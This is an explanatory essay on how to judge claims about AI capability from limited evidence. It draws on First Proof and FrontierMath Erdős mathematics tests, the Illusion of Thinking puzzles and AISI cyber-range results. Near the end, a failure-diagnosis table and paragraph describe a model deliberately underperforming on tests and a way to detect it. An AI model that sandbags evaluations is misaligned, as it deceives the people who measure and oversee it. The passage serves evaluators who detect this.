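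Models' mistakes have patterns too. GPT-3.5 kept giving the answer from the standard story, GPT-4 decoded ciphers into probable sentences, and several models subtracted any number that looked relevant. Testers can write questions to catch these habits, just as teachers write questions to catch confusion about decimals. Kosinski's true-belief controls, for example, add little difficulty for a reader who has followed the story, but they expose a model that is repeating the label. These questions cover only the habits that somebody has already noticed, and a new model may have others.

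## Test tasks chosen in advance from the class

To find out how often a model would succeed on other tasks in the class, someone has to test it on a *sample*, a set of tasks chosen to represent the class before anyone knows how the model will do on them. Testing it on changed versions of a task it has already solved doesn't show this.

A selection of successes can't show how often a model succeeds across a class of problems. OpenAI's 1 August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), presents "a selection of ten results" from Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company also tried other major problems without success, but Brown doesn't say how many. OpenAI put the cost of the ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each, which leaves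 out whatever it spent on the problems Astra failed to solve.

### How to draw a sample

Suppose that a model has perfectly transcribed one very hard handwritten letter, and an archive wants to know whether it can transcribe the other 3,000 in the collection. The archive could find out in six steps:

1. Define the class. The archive writes down which letters count, and whether they include the water-damaged ones. Otherwise somebody may decide later that the letters the model got wrong were never part of the claim.
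2. Choose the letters before running the model. A random draw of 60 gives every letter the same chance of selection.
3. Fix the model version, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts per letter.
4. Exclude human help. Nobody rewrites the prompt after a bad result or picks the best of three transcriptions. If staff will help the model in daily use, the test can include the same help, provided the archive specifies it beforehand.
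5. Set the pass mark, then grade blind. The graders don't know which system, or which colleague, produced each transcription.
6. Report all 60 results, including any letter on which the software crashed.

If 300 of the 3,000 letters are damaged, a random draw of 60 will contain only about six damaged ones. To learn more about those, the archive could draw 30 damaged and 30 undamaged letters, which is called *stratified sampling*. It then has to weight each group's result by that group's share of the collection. If the model gets 90% of the undamaged letters and 30% of the damaged ones right, it gets 60% of the sample right, but the estimate for the whole collection is 84% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%).

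### How benchmarks choose their tasks

Few benchmarks follow a procedure like this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Just 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their tasks at random, and 7.0% drew all of them that way. Another 12.3% relied entirely on *convenience sampling*, using whatever tasks were already available. More than half used *targeted sampling* for at least some tasks, mapping out a range of tasks and deliberately picking from it. Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare results.

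Convenience sampling can mislead even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on AIME doesn't predict how well it will handle harder numbers.

The review makes eight recommendations. Researchers should define the ability precisely, separate it from unrelated skills such as producing a required format, and choose representative tasks, preferably by random or stratified sampling. They should also acknowledge the limits of reused datasets, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and explain why the benchmark is relevant to real applications. Bean and colleagues add that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one. The review's percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the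 same papers agreed only moderately. It also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Random sampling also requires a list of the whole class. The archive has a catalogue of its letters, but nobody has a list of all the lemmas (minor theorems that help to prove larger ones) in current mathematical research. The First Proof project collected unpublished problems to try to sample that class without a list. It ran three batches of ten problems in 2026, under increasingly strict rules.

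### February: an open contest

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas from their own unpublished work and gave anyone a week to prove them with AI. This fixed the tasks in advance, but the organisers did not run the systems, limit the number of attempts or formally grade the answers.

People soon disagreed about how much humans had helped. The rules excluded human mathematical input, but *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues with a model. OpenAI's in-house models worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, and that the process was not as clean as it would like in a properly controlled evaluation. Google DeepMind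 said that no human had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers could not verify this.

Some of the proofs were also disputed. OpenAI initially thought six of its ten proofs were probably right, but mathematicians quickly pointed to possible holes in at least one. A month later, Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported five correct proofs for OpenAI and six for Aletheia, with experts divided over one of the six. Together the two companies' systems seemed to have solved about eight problems, at least partially. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' own tests, and outside groups using harnesses added one more. Better unreleased models, better harnesses or undisclosed human help could each explain the gap, but we can't tell which from the February results.

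Two of the ten problems turned out to be contaminated. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of the two problems that public models solved. For the other contaminated problem, an archived copy of a contributor's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the public models still failed to fill in the gaps.

### June: the organisers run the test

In the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses built on them, which ruled out Aletheia. Each system received the ten problems in a single file and had 24 hours to return ten proofs, with no further interaction. The contributors had agreed not to discuss their problems with an AI system except in a setting that retained no data. Each contributor had a proof of at most eight pages.

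Thirty expert referees graded the 39 proofs the systems returned, with two or three referees for each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names. A proof passed if the editors, after reading the referees' reports, judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. A proof with an error or gap could pass only if the referees were so confident an expert could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction.

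| System | Proofs that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014, estimated |

These scores come from counting the editors' decisions on each problem, and press accounts differ slightly. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) also gives the best system six, but ranks UCLA's harness above ChatGPT, although both passed the same five problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT four to five, explaining that some proofs were on the border between minor and major revisions.

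ProofCouncil's score also depends on how one treats a technical fault. It returned nothing for Problem 6 because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem and ChatGPT solved that one. But if the rules are fixed in advance, the blank counts as a failure unless the rules already cover such faults. When announcing its October results, First Proof said that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, two more than in June. This implies a June score of seven, one more than the published decisions support.

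Together, the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems, one more than ProofCouncil did alone.

The results also show that the class is hard to describe. Contributors had to say in advance how difficult their problem was, often by giving the time they had spent on it. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious effort by two mathematicians, and both ChatGPT and UCLA's harness solved it essentially flawlessly. Problem 4 took its contributor about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder but tended to be further from anything in the literature. Problem 2 fits this explanation. Its contributor had spent about four years, off and on, solving a closely related problem, and three systems succeeded by adapting his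 published proof. Ten problems can only suggest a pattern, but anyone using these results to predict success on a new lemma should probably consider how close it is to published work as well as how long it would take a person.

### How screening changes the class

Before the June test, contributors tried their problems on several models available in April, including versions of GPT-5.5, with a time limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers used. The June scores therefore measure performance on research lemmas with short proofs that the April models had failed to find in half an hour, not on research lemmas with short proofs in general.

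Suppose, for example, that there are 100 lemmas and current models can solve 40 of them. The organisers drop those 40 and keep the other 60. A newer model can solve all 40 of the discarded lemmas and 20 of the remaining 60, so its success rate is 60% on the original class and 33% on the screened one. A mathematician who gives it whatever lemma comes up next should expect the higher rate.

The effect may have been small in June. The organisers discarded only two problems at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model's search found a reference that nearly settled it. But they had also asked contributors for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, which probably kept out many routine lemmas before any model saw them.

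Screening out the problems that certain models solve also makes those models look weaker than they are. A model that solves a problem in half its attempts has a 50% chance of failing the single screening attempt, which would keep the problem in the test. The models used for screening therefore start with a score of zero on the remaining problems, though some would do better on a second attempt. This biases the test against them in comparisons with a system that wasn't used for screening.

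### October: ten new problems and five systems

For the third batch, First Proof raised the maximum length of the known proofs to 12 pages and tested five systems between 2 and 5 October. Referees scored each answer on a scale from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and that declining to answer scored 0. The negative scores were meant to encourage systems to decline rather than submit a wrong answer. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models that each system used.

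| System | Models it used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | none besides itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean all used Astra, yet their scores ranged from four to nine, so a claim that "Astra can prove research lemmas" should also specify the harness. Adding a harness didn't always help, since MerLean got fewer right than Astra did alone. The comparison with Siege and Humanize is less clear, because only the three Astra systems could search the web.

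Siege declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Its score of three out of ten is the relevant figure for someone who needs all ten solved, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer it gives should use three out of five, which is closer to Astra's seven out of ten.

Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. First Proof (2026) reports that every answer from Humanize contained major errors, and that reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. But the test included only one open-weight system, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to Kimi K3 and how much to the harness.

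OpenAI's entry got five problems right in June and seven in October. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Those changes also make it unsafe to attribute the whole rise to a better model.

### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 conjectures and one budget

First Proof's contributors know that every problem has a solution. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom chose problems that nobody had solved, partly because a model can't have memorised a proof that doesn't exist. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures by targeted sampling, taking only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A random sample of 68 from the 652 open problems on his site would have estimated the success rate on open Erdős problems in general, many of which are obscure. An earlier test by a DeepMind team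 covered the 353 statements that volunteers had already translated into Lean, which is closer to convenience sampling.

The 68 conjectures are not all independent. Seven concern *Sidon sets*, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so one new idea might settle several of them. Three others respectively give 5, 6 and 7 as the exact answer to the same problem, so at most one of them can be true.

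All five models used the same harness, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A budget fixed in advance also requires prices fixed in advance. Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra before OpenAI had published its prices, so the harness charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and the attempts that ran out of money had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and disallowed a third solution, to a problem that Erdős first posed in 1931, because it had cost $405. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, since Astra could see how much money it had left and might have paced its work differently had it seen the true figure. When it had really spent $300, the harness still showed about $140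 remaining.

### Why one model scores 70% and 3%

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems in one test and two of 68 in the other. The two tests differ in many ways.

| | First Proof, October | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Known solution | yes, at most 12 pages | none |
| Selection | lemmas from contributors' research | hard, interesting open conjectures |
| Form of the answer | a written proof, graded by referees | a Lean proof, checked by software |
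| Cost | about $36 for all ten | up to $300 for each |
| Time | 24 hours for all ten | up to 72 hours for each |
| Access to literature | web search | offline copies of papers up to 2022 |
| Version of Astra | public release | pre-release |
| Harness | none beyond OpenAI's own service | tools and the ability to delegate work |

A smaller budget can't explain why Astra did far worse on the Erdős problems than in First Proof. Its First Proof answers cost an average of $3.60 per problem, while its failed attempts at Erdős problems each cost about 150 times as much. A larger budget might still have produced more solutions, as some further attempts outside the main test did.

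Difficulty and formalisation are harder to separate. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's mathematical library lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom say their scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability. They report that Astra's other 66 attempts produced no verified proof, but not how many contained a correct argument in ordinary mathematical language. OpenAI says that Astra translated all ten of its August results into Lean, so formalisation isn't generally beyond it. But in those cases the arguments already existed, people had helped to write them up, and OpenAI's $2,000 estimate covers only the cost of finding the solutions.

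Two experiments could separate these causes. Epoch could ask Astra for Lean proofs of the October problems, at $300 each. If it still solved about seven, formalisation would explain little of the gap. Or referees could check the failed Erdős attempts for correct arguments. For now, the most likely main cause is that the Erdős problems are much harder, since mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades. The data don't establish this, and they can't measure the smaller effects of the pre-release version, the harness or the restricted access to literature.

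A model would probably succeed on between 3% and 70% of the new lemmas that a mathematician hopes are true. The 70% is probably too high for her because she doesn't know whether a lemma has a 12-page proof, or whether it is true at all. First Proof's contributors knew both about their problems, and several of the June problems revealed the answer by asking for a proof of a stated result. The 3% is probably too low because most of her lemmas would be easier than Bloom's conjectures.

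### What a sample costs and how long it lasts

Good sampling takes a lot of work, mainly because people have to check the answers. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings in June was "how hard it is to check these solutions". For that batch, referees met at Harvard for two days to do work that, according to Scientific American, normally takes half a year or more for a typical proof. The systems can also be expensive to run. Running ProofCouncil on Problem 4 alone cost $951, and it failed to solve the problem.

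FrontierMath Erdős shifts work from people to computers. Testing another model requires no new referees, but the main run for Astra cost roughly $20,000. Bloom also had to check that each conjecture Epoch translated into Lean matched the original problem.

First Proof's results went out of date within months. No public system solved more than three problems in February, but the best solved six in June and nine in October. ProofCouncil's costs fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. The organisers publish the problems and solutions after every batch so that others can inspect them. Newer models may have been trained on this material, so testing them fairly requires new problems and another round of refereeing. On FrontierMath Erdős, testers can drop any conjecture that somebody solved before a new model's training data ended, but the sample shrinks each time.

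A sample can also become too easy. In October at least one system solved each of the ten problems, so they leave almost no room to measure improvement in later systems. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027, along with a separate test of open-weight systems to find out how they fail.

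## Calculate what the results support

Chance affects any score based on a few tasks or attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's October batch, but it might have solved five or nine of another ten from the same contributors. A short calculation gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result. The range applies to different things depending on whether the ten attempts were at ten different tasks or all at the same one.

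### What one result supports

Suppose a system attempts a task once and succeeds. Two standard methods give a range for *p*, its probability of success in one attempt.

The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out the values of *p* that would make the result very surprising. For *s* successes in *n* attempts, its lower limit *L* and upper limit *U* satisfy

P(*s* or more successes, if *p* = *L*) = 2.5%

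P(*s* or fewer successes, if *p* = *U*) = 2.5%.

With a single attempt, the probability of one or more successes is *p*, so *L* is 2.5%. A success is consistent with even the highest value of *p*, so *U* is 100%. By the same reasoning, one failure gives an interval from 0% to 97.5%. The "95%" describes the method, which gives intervals that contain the true value in at least 95% of experiments over the long run.

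The *Bayesian* method starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each value of *p* was before the results. A uniform prior makes all values from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Multiplying this prior by the probability of the results, *p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*), gives the distribution Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1), whose mean is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After one success in one attempt, the mean is 2/3 and the probability that *p* lies below any value *x* is *x*². So 2.5% of the probability lies below √0.025, or 16%, and another 2.5% lies above √0.975, or 99%.

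| Result | Exact 95% interval | Mean with a uniform prior | 95% interval with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% | 33% | 1% to 84% |
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| 7 of 10 (Astra, First Proof) | 35% to 93% | 67% | 39% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil, First Proof) | 55% to 99.7% | 83% | 59% to 98% |
| 2 of 68 (Astra, FrontierMath Erdős) | 0.4% to 10% | 4% | 0.9% to 10% |

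One success in one attempt and seven in ten give the same mean estimate, 67%, but the range is much narrower after ten attempts. After a single attempt, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Someone who expected a success rate of about 3% on hard open conjectures, with as much confidence as 33 earlier attempts would give them, could start from Beta(1, 32). One success would then raise their estimate from 3% to 6% (2/34). Anyone who reports a Bayesian estimate from so little data should therefore state the prior.

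Many reports use a simpler formula, the observed success rate *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), so it works for large samples but not for small ones. One success in one attempt gives an interval from 100% to 100%, and 2 of 68 gives −1% to 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The paper recommends the uniform-prior interval or another formula, the Wilson interval, over exact intervals, which tend to be wider than necessary.

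### When nothing succeeds

If a system fails *n* times in a row, its success rate is probably low, but how low depends on *n*. If the success rate is *p*, the probability of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* attempts with no successes, we can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

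GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, so the rule puts its success rate on such conjectures below 4.4%. That limit applies only to this model, harness and budget. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, many of the conjectures solved since then were settled by proofs OpenAI released in October. The rule is too crude when there are few attempts. After three failures, it gives a limit of 100%, while the exact calculation gives 63%.

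Astra's 2 of 68 is weak evidence that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved two conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, and their results on the other 66 were the same. If the models were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model, so both would favour the same one half the time. ProofCouncil's lead of nine to seven over Astra in First Proof is also weak evidence. Even if ProofCouncil solved everything Astra did plus two more, which is the best case for ProofCouncil, two equally good systems would produce a split that one-sided half the time. The repeated attempts provide more evidence for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

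### Repeated attempts at the same conjectures

Epoch AI made further attempts at the Erdős conjectures with the same pre-release version of Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the model solved five conjectures at least once across the benchmark run and these further attempts.

| Conjecture | Solved in | Exact 95% interval for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | 54% to 100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
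| 1 | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |

Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, two to five on each, and never succeeded. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3%.

The results can't be explained by the same 7.3% success rate for every conjecture. At that rate, the chance of solving a given conjecture six times out of six is (14/192)⁶, or about 1.5 in ten million. We singled out conjecture 74 because it had this record, so we should consider the chance that any of the 61 conjectures would have it, which is still below one in 100,000. The 14 successes were also limited to five conjectures, but if they had fallen at random among the 192 attempts, they would have been spread over about 13.

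Epoch did not plan these attempts as an experiment. The budgets, the agent's set-up and the number of attempts varied, and Adamczewski and Bloom stress that the results are not a benchmark score. But differences in budget are unlikely to have produced the pattern. The six solutions to conjecture 74 cost between $47 and $271 each, while Astra's failed attempts in the benchmark run each cost over $500. The uneven number of attempts does distort the 7.3% average, which counts conjecture 74 six times and most others about three times. Giving each of the 61 conjectures equal weight lowers the average to 5.2%.

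After an initial look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 contain three distinct arguments, so its success on that conjecture doesn't seem to depend on finding one particular idea. They think the four proofs of conjecture 126 also contain three distinct arguments, while the two disproofs of conjecture 1 are essentially the same.

Averaged over the 61 conjectures, one attempt succeeds 5.2% of the time, and two attempts at the same conjecture both succeed about 3.6% of the time. (For conjecture 1, for example, one of the six possible pairs of attempts consists of two successes.) If Astra solves a randomly picked conjecture once, a rough estimate of its chance of solving that conjecture again is 3.6% divided by 5.2%, or about 68%. Its chance of solving a different conjecture, also picked at random, is still about 5%.

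GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, showed a similar pattern on 48 very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs that each solved six problems. Together they solved eight different problems, so four were solved in both runs. GPT-5 Pro therefore had a 67% chance of solving a problem in one run if it had solved it in the other (4 of 6), and a 5% chance if it had not (2 of 42). The two runs used different software, which may explain some of the differences between them.

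The 172 failures don't show that any particular one of the 56 conjectures is beyond Astra's ability. If Astra failed a conjecture three times, its success rate on that conjecture could still be as high as 63%. Conjectures 548 and 571 each took more than one attempt to solve, and others might too. Reaching the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, so finding out by making more attempts would be expensive.

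### Why repeats can't replace new tasks

A formula shows what each kind of additional attempt contributes. Suppose a tester draws *m* tasks at random from a class and makes *r* attempts at each. Let μ be the average success rate over the whole class. The result of any one attempt differs from μ for two reasons:

- The task may be easier or harder for this system than the average task. Call the variance of the tasks' success rates B, for "between tasks".
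- The system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Call the average variance of repeated attempts at the same task W, for "within tasks".

Averaging over *m* tasks divides B by *m*. Averaging over all the attempts divides W by *mr*. If the tasks and attempts are independent, the variances add up:

Variance of the estimate of μ = B/*m* + W/(*mr*).

Repeating the same tasks more times increases *r*, which shrinks only the W term, so the variance never falls below B/*m*. Only adding tasks can reduce B/*m*. Repeats measure how reliably the system does the tasks already tested, so measuring generalisation requires more tasks.

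*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Here is what a tester could do with 60 attempts on such tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error of the estimate for the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 29 percentage points |
| 6 | 10 | 13 |
| 60 | 1 | 6.5 |

Sixty attempts at one task would measure the system's reliability on that task with a standard error of at most about 6.5 points, but would leave its success rate across the class almost unknown. The tester couldn't even calculate the 29 points from the results, because one task gives no information about how much tasks differ.

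Repeating tasks is still useful when new ones are hard to obtain. In Miller's example, making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, making four cuts it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. For Astra on the Erdős conjectures, a rough estimate from the repeated attempts suggests that repeats could cut the variance by at most about a third, because the other two-thirds comes from differences between conjectures. Doubling the number of conjectures would halve the variance.

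Miller advises testers against making a model more consistent by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. At a temperature of zero, a model may always get a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. This removes the variation within tasks but increases the variation between them. In one of his examples, B triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

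Some published error bars are too narrow because their calculation assumes that repeated attempts, or closely related questions, are independent. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which group attempts at the same task or questions about the same passage. On one reading test, where each passage has many questions, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For Astra's 14 successes in 192 attempts, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and the clustered formula gives about 3.8. Even 3.8 may be too small, because Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also understate uncertainty in small samples.

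### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have run into this problem too. Suppose a researcher times 1,000 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. With that many participants, the researcher can be very sure of the result for these words. But the 20 nouns might happen to be unusually easy, and adding participants won't reveal it. Generalizing from these words to all nouns and verbs without accounting for this is a mistake that the psychologist Herbert Clark named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Treating the words as a *fixed effect* supports conclusions only about the words tested. To make claims about nouns in general, researchers have to treat the words as a *random effect*, meaning a sample from a larger set, which makes their intervals wider.

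Tal Yarkoni later extended the argument in "The Generalizability Crisis". He wrote that psychologists routinely make broad claims when their statistics cover only the particular stimuli, tasks and settings they used. A developer makes the same mistake by announcing that a model "can write software" after running it 100 times on one coding problem.

It also affects studies that criticise models. *GSM-Symbolic*, which changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, had 5,000 altered questions, but they came from only 100 templates. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 25 models from *GSM-Symbolic* and analysed the results with a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty. They found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight of the 20.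 For four of those, the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the larger numbers in the altered questions.

The other 12 models may still have been affected, because with only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also left out the versions with irrelevant details, where scores had fallen the most. But their result means that the 5,000 questions support a much less precise conclusion than a reader might expect from that many.

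A claim about only the questions in a test doesn't need the wider interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a system's performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a system's results vary when it repeats the same question, so enough repeats can measure it to any desired precision. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions were in the test. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

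Results with the same average can also vary in different ways. NIST describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one on reading simple tables and the other on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their results varied more between questions. Someone using them to read tables would therefore gain more from finding out which questions they get wrong, while asking each question several times would help more with judging arguments.

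Generalized accuracy is the relevant measure for a claim about similar tasks. The set of similar tasks has to match how the tester chose the sample, because no formula can correct for an unrepresentative sample. Astra's interval of 0.4% to 10% applies to conjectures that Bloom might have picked in the same way, not to open problems in general.

### How the use sets the standard

The amount of evidence needed depends on how someone plans to use the system. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The test was a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding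 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Someone defending a similar network mainly needs to know whether the model can complete such an attack, and one success would have been enough to show that it can. An attacker can also try again. If *p* is 30% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. The exact interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is 7% to 65%, and even at the lower end, the chance over five attempts is about 29%.

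The same result is less conclusive for a security firm that wants the model to complete every authorised test on the first try. A success rate of 90% under these conditions is hard to reconcile with the result, but the rate could plausibly be as low as one in 15 or as high as nearly two in three. AISI also expects that the model would do better with more than the 100 million tokens it was allowed.

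All ten attempts were on one range, so the interval estimates the model's reliability on that range, not on other networks. Another 100 attempts on the same range wouldn't change that. AISI notes that the range had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, three more than the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least three would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* contains better evidence of improvement, since the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before. In that report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range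 in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 in an earlier test described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a difference far too small to show any change in ability.

Handing over work without checking it requires much more evidence. The rule of three also gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of successes. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 29 successes without a failure. Showing 95% reliability with the same confidence takes 59, and showing 99% takes 299, which is close to METR's estimate of about 300 tasks for measuring a 99% time horizon. If the claim covers a class of tasks, each success has to be on a different task.

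In AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest, each of which takes an expert eight hours or more. These repeated successes are good evidence that it is reliable on those six. But if we treat the six as a random sample of such tasks, the exact lower confidence limit for the share it can reliably do is only 54%. AISI's error bars account for this uncertainty by resampling the tasks as well as the attempts.

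The number of attempts matters just as much when a model is reported to have failed. In April, AISI also wrote that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but didn't say how many attempts the model had made. In May, the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A system with a 30% success rate fails a single attempt 70% of the time, five in a row 17% of the time and ten in a row 3% of the time. So the April report might be strong evidence against a 30% success rate or hardly any, depending on the number of attempts.

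## Find out why a failure happened before concluding from it

A system that fails ten times in a row may still be able to do the task. Ten failures are unlikely to be bad luck, but all ten attempts may share a fault, such as a question with no answer or a limit that cuts every answer short, and each possible cause needs a different check.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The task is unclear or impossible | Have a person or an ordinary program solve it from the same instructions |
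| The grading is wrong | Put a known correct answer through the grader, and read some answers it rejected |
| A full answer exceeds the output limit | Calculate how long a full answer would be, and see whether the model's answer breaks off |
| The model lacks a tool or information it would have in real use | Read the log, supply what is missing and rerun |
| The prompt is poor | Write several prompts in advance and report the results of all of them |
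| The budget is too small | Double the time or money and see whether the score rises |
| Chance | Repeat the attempt |
| The model refused | Read the answer, then set a harmless task that needs the same skill |
| The model did badly on purpose | Change the stated consequences of a high score and compare the results |

A score of zero looks the same whatever caused it, so it makes sense to read the model's answers first. A refusal or a list that breaks off takes seconds to spot there.

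Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause to detect, because the wrong answers can look like ordinary mistakes. A multiple-choice test sometimes reveals it. Guessing on 100 questions with four options each gives about 25 correct answers, so if a model gets only five right, either the answer key is wrong or the model can recognise many of the right answers and is avoiding them.

### The Illusion of Thinking

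In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a much-discussed argument from failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
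- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers in a row by sliding them or jumping over one of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** get several actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models had to write out every move without tools. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked the moves. One illegal move made the attempt a failure.

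Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they started using fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

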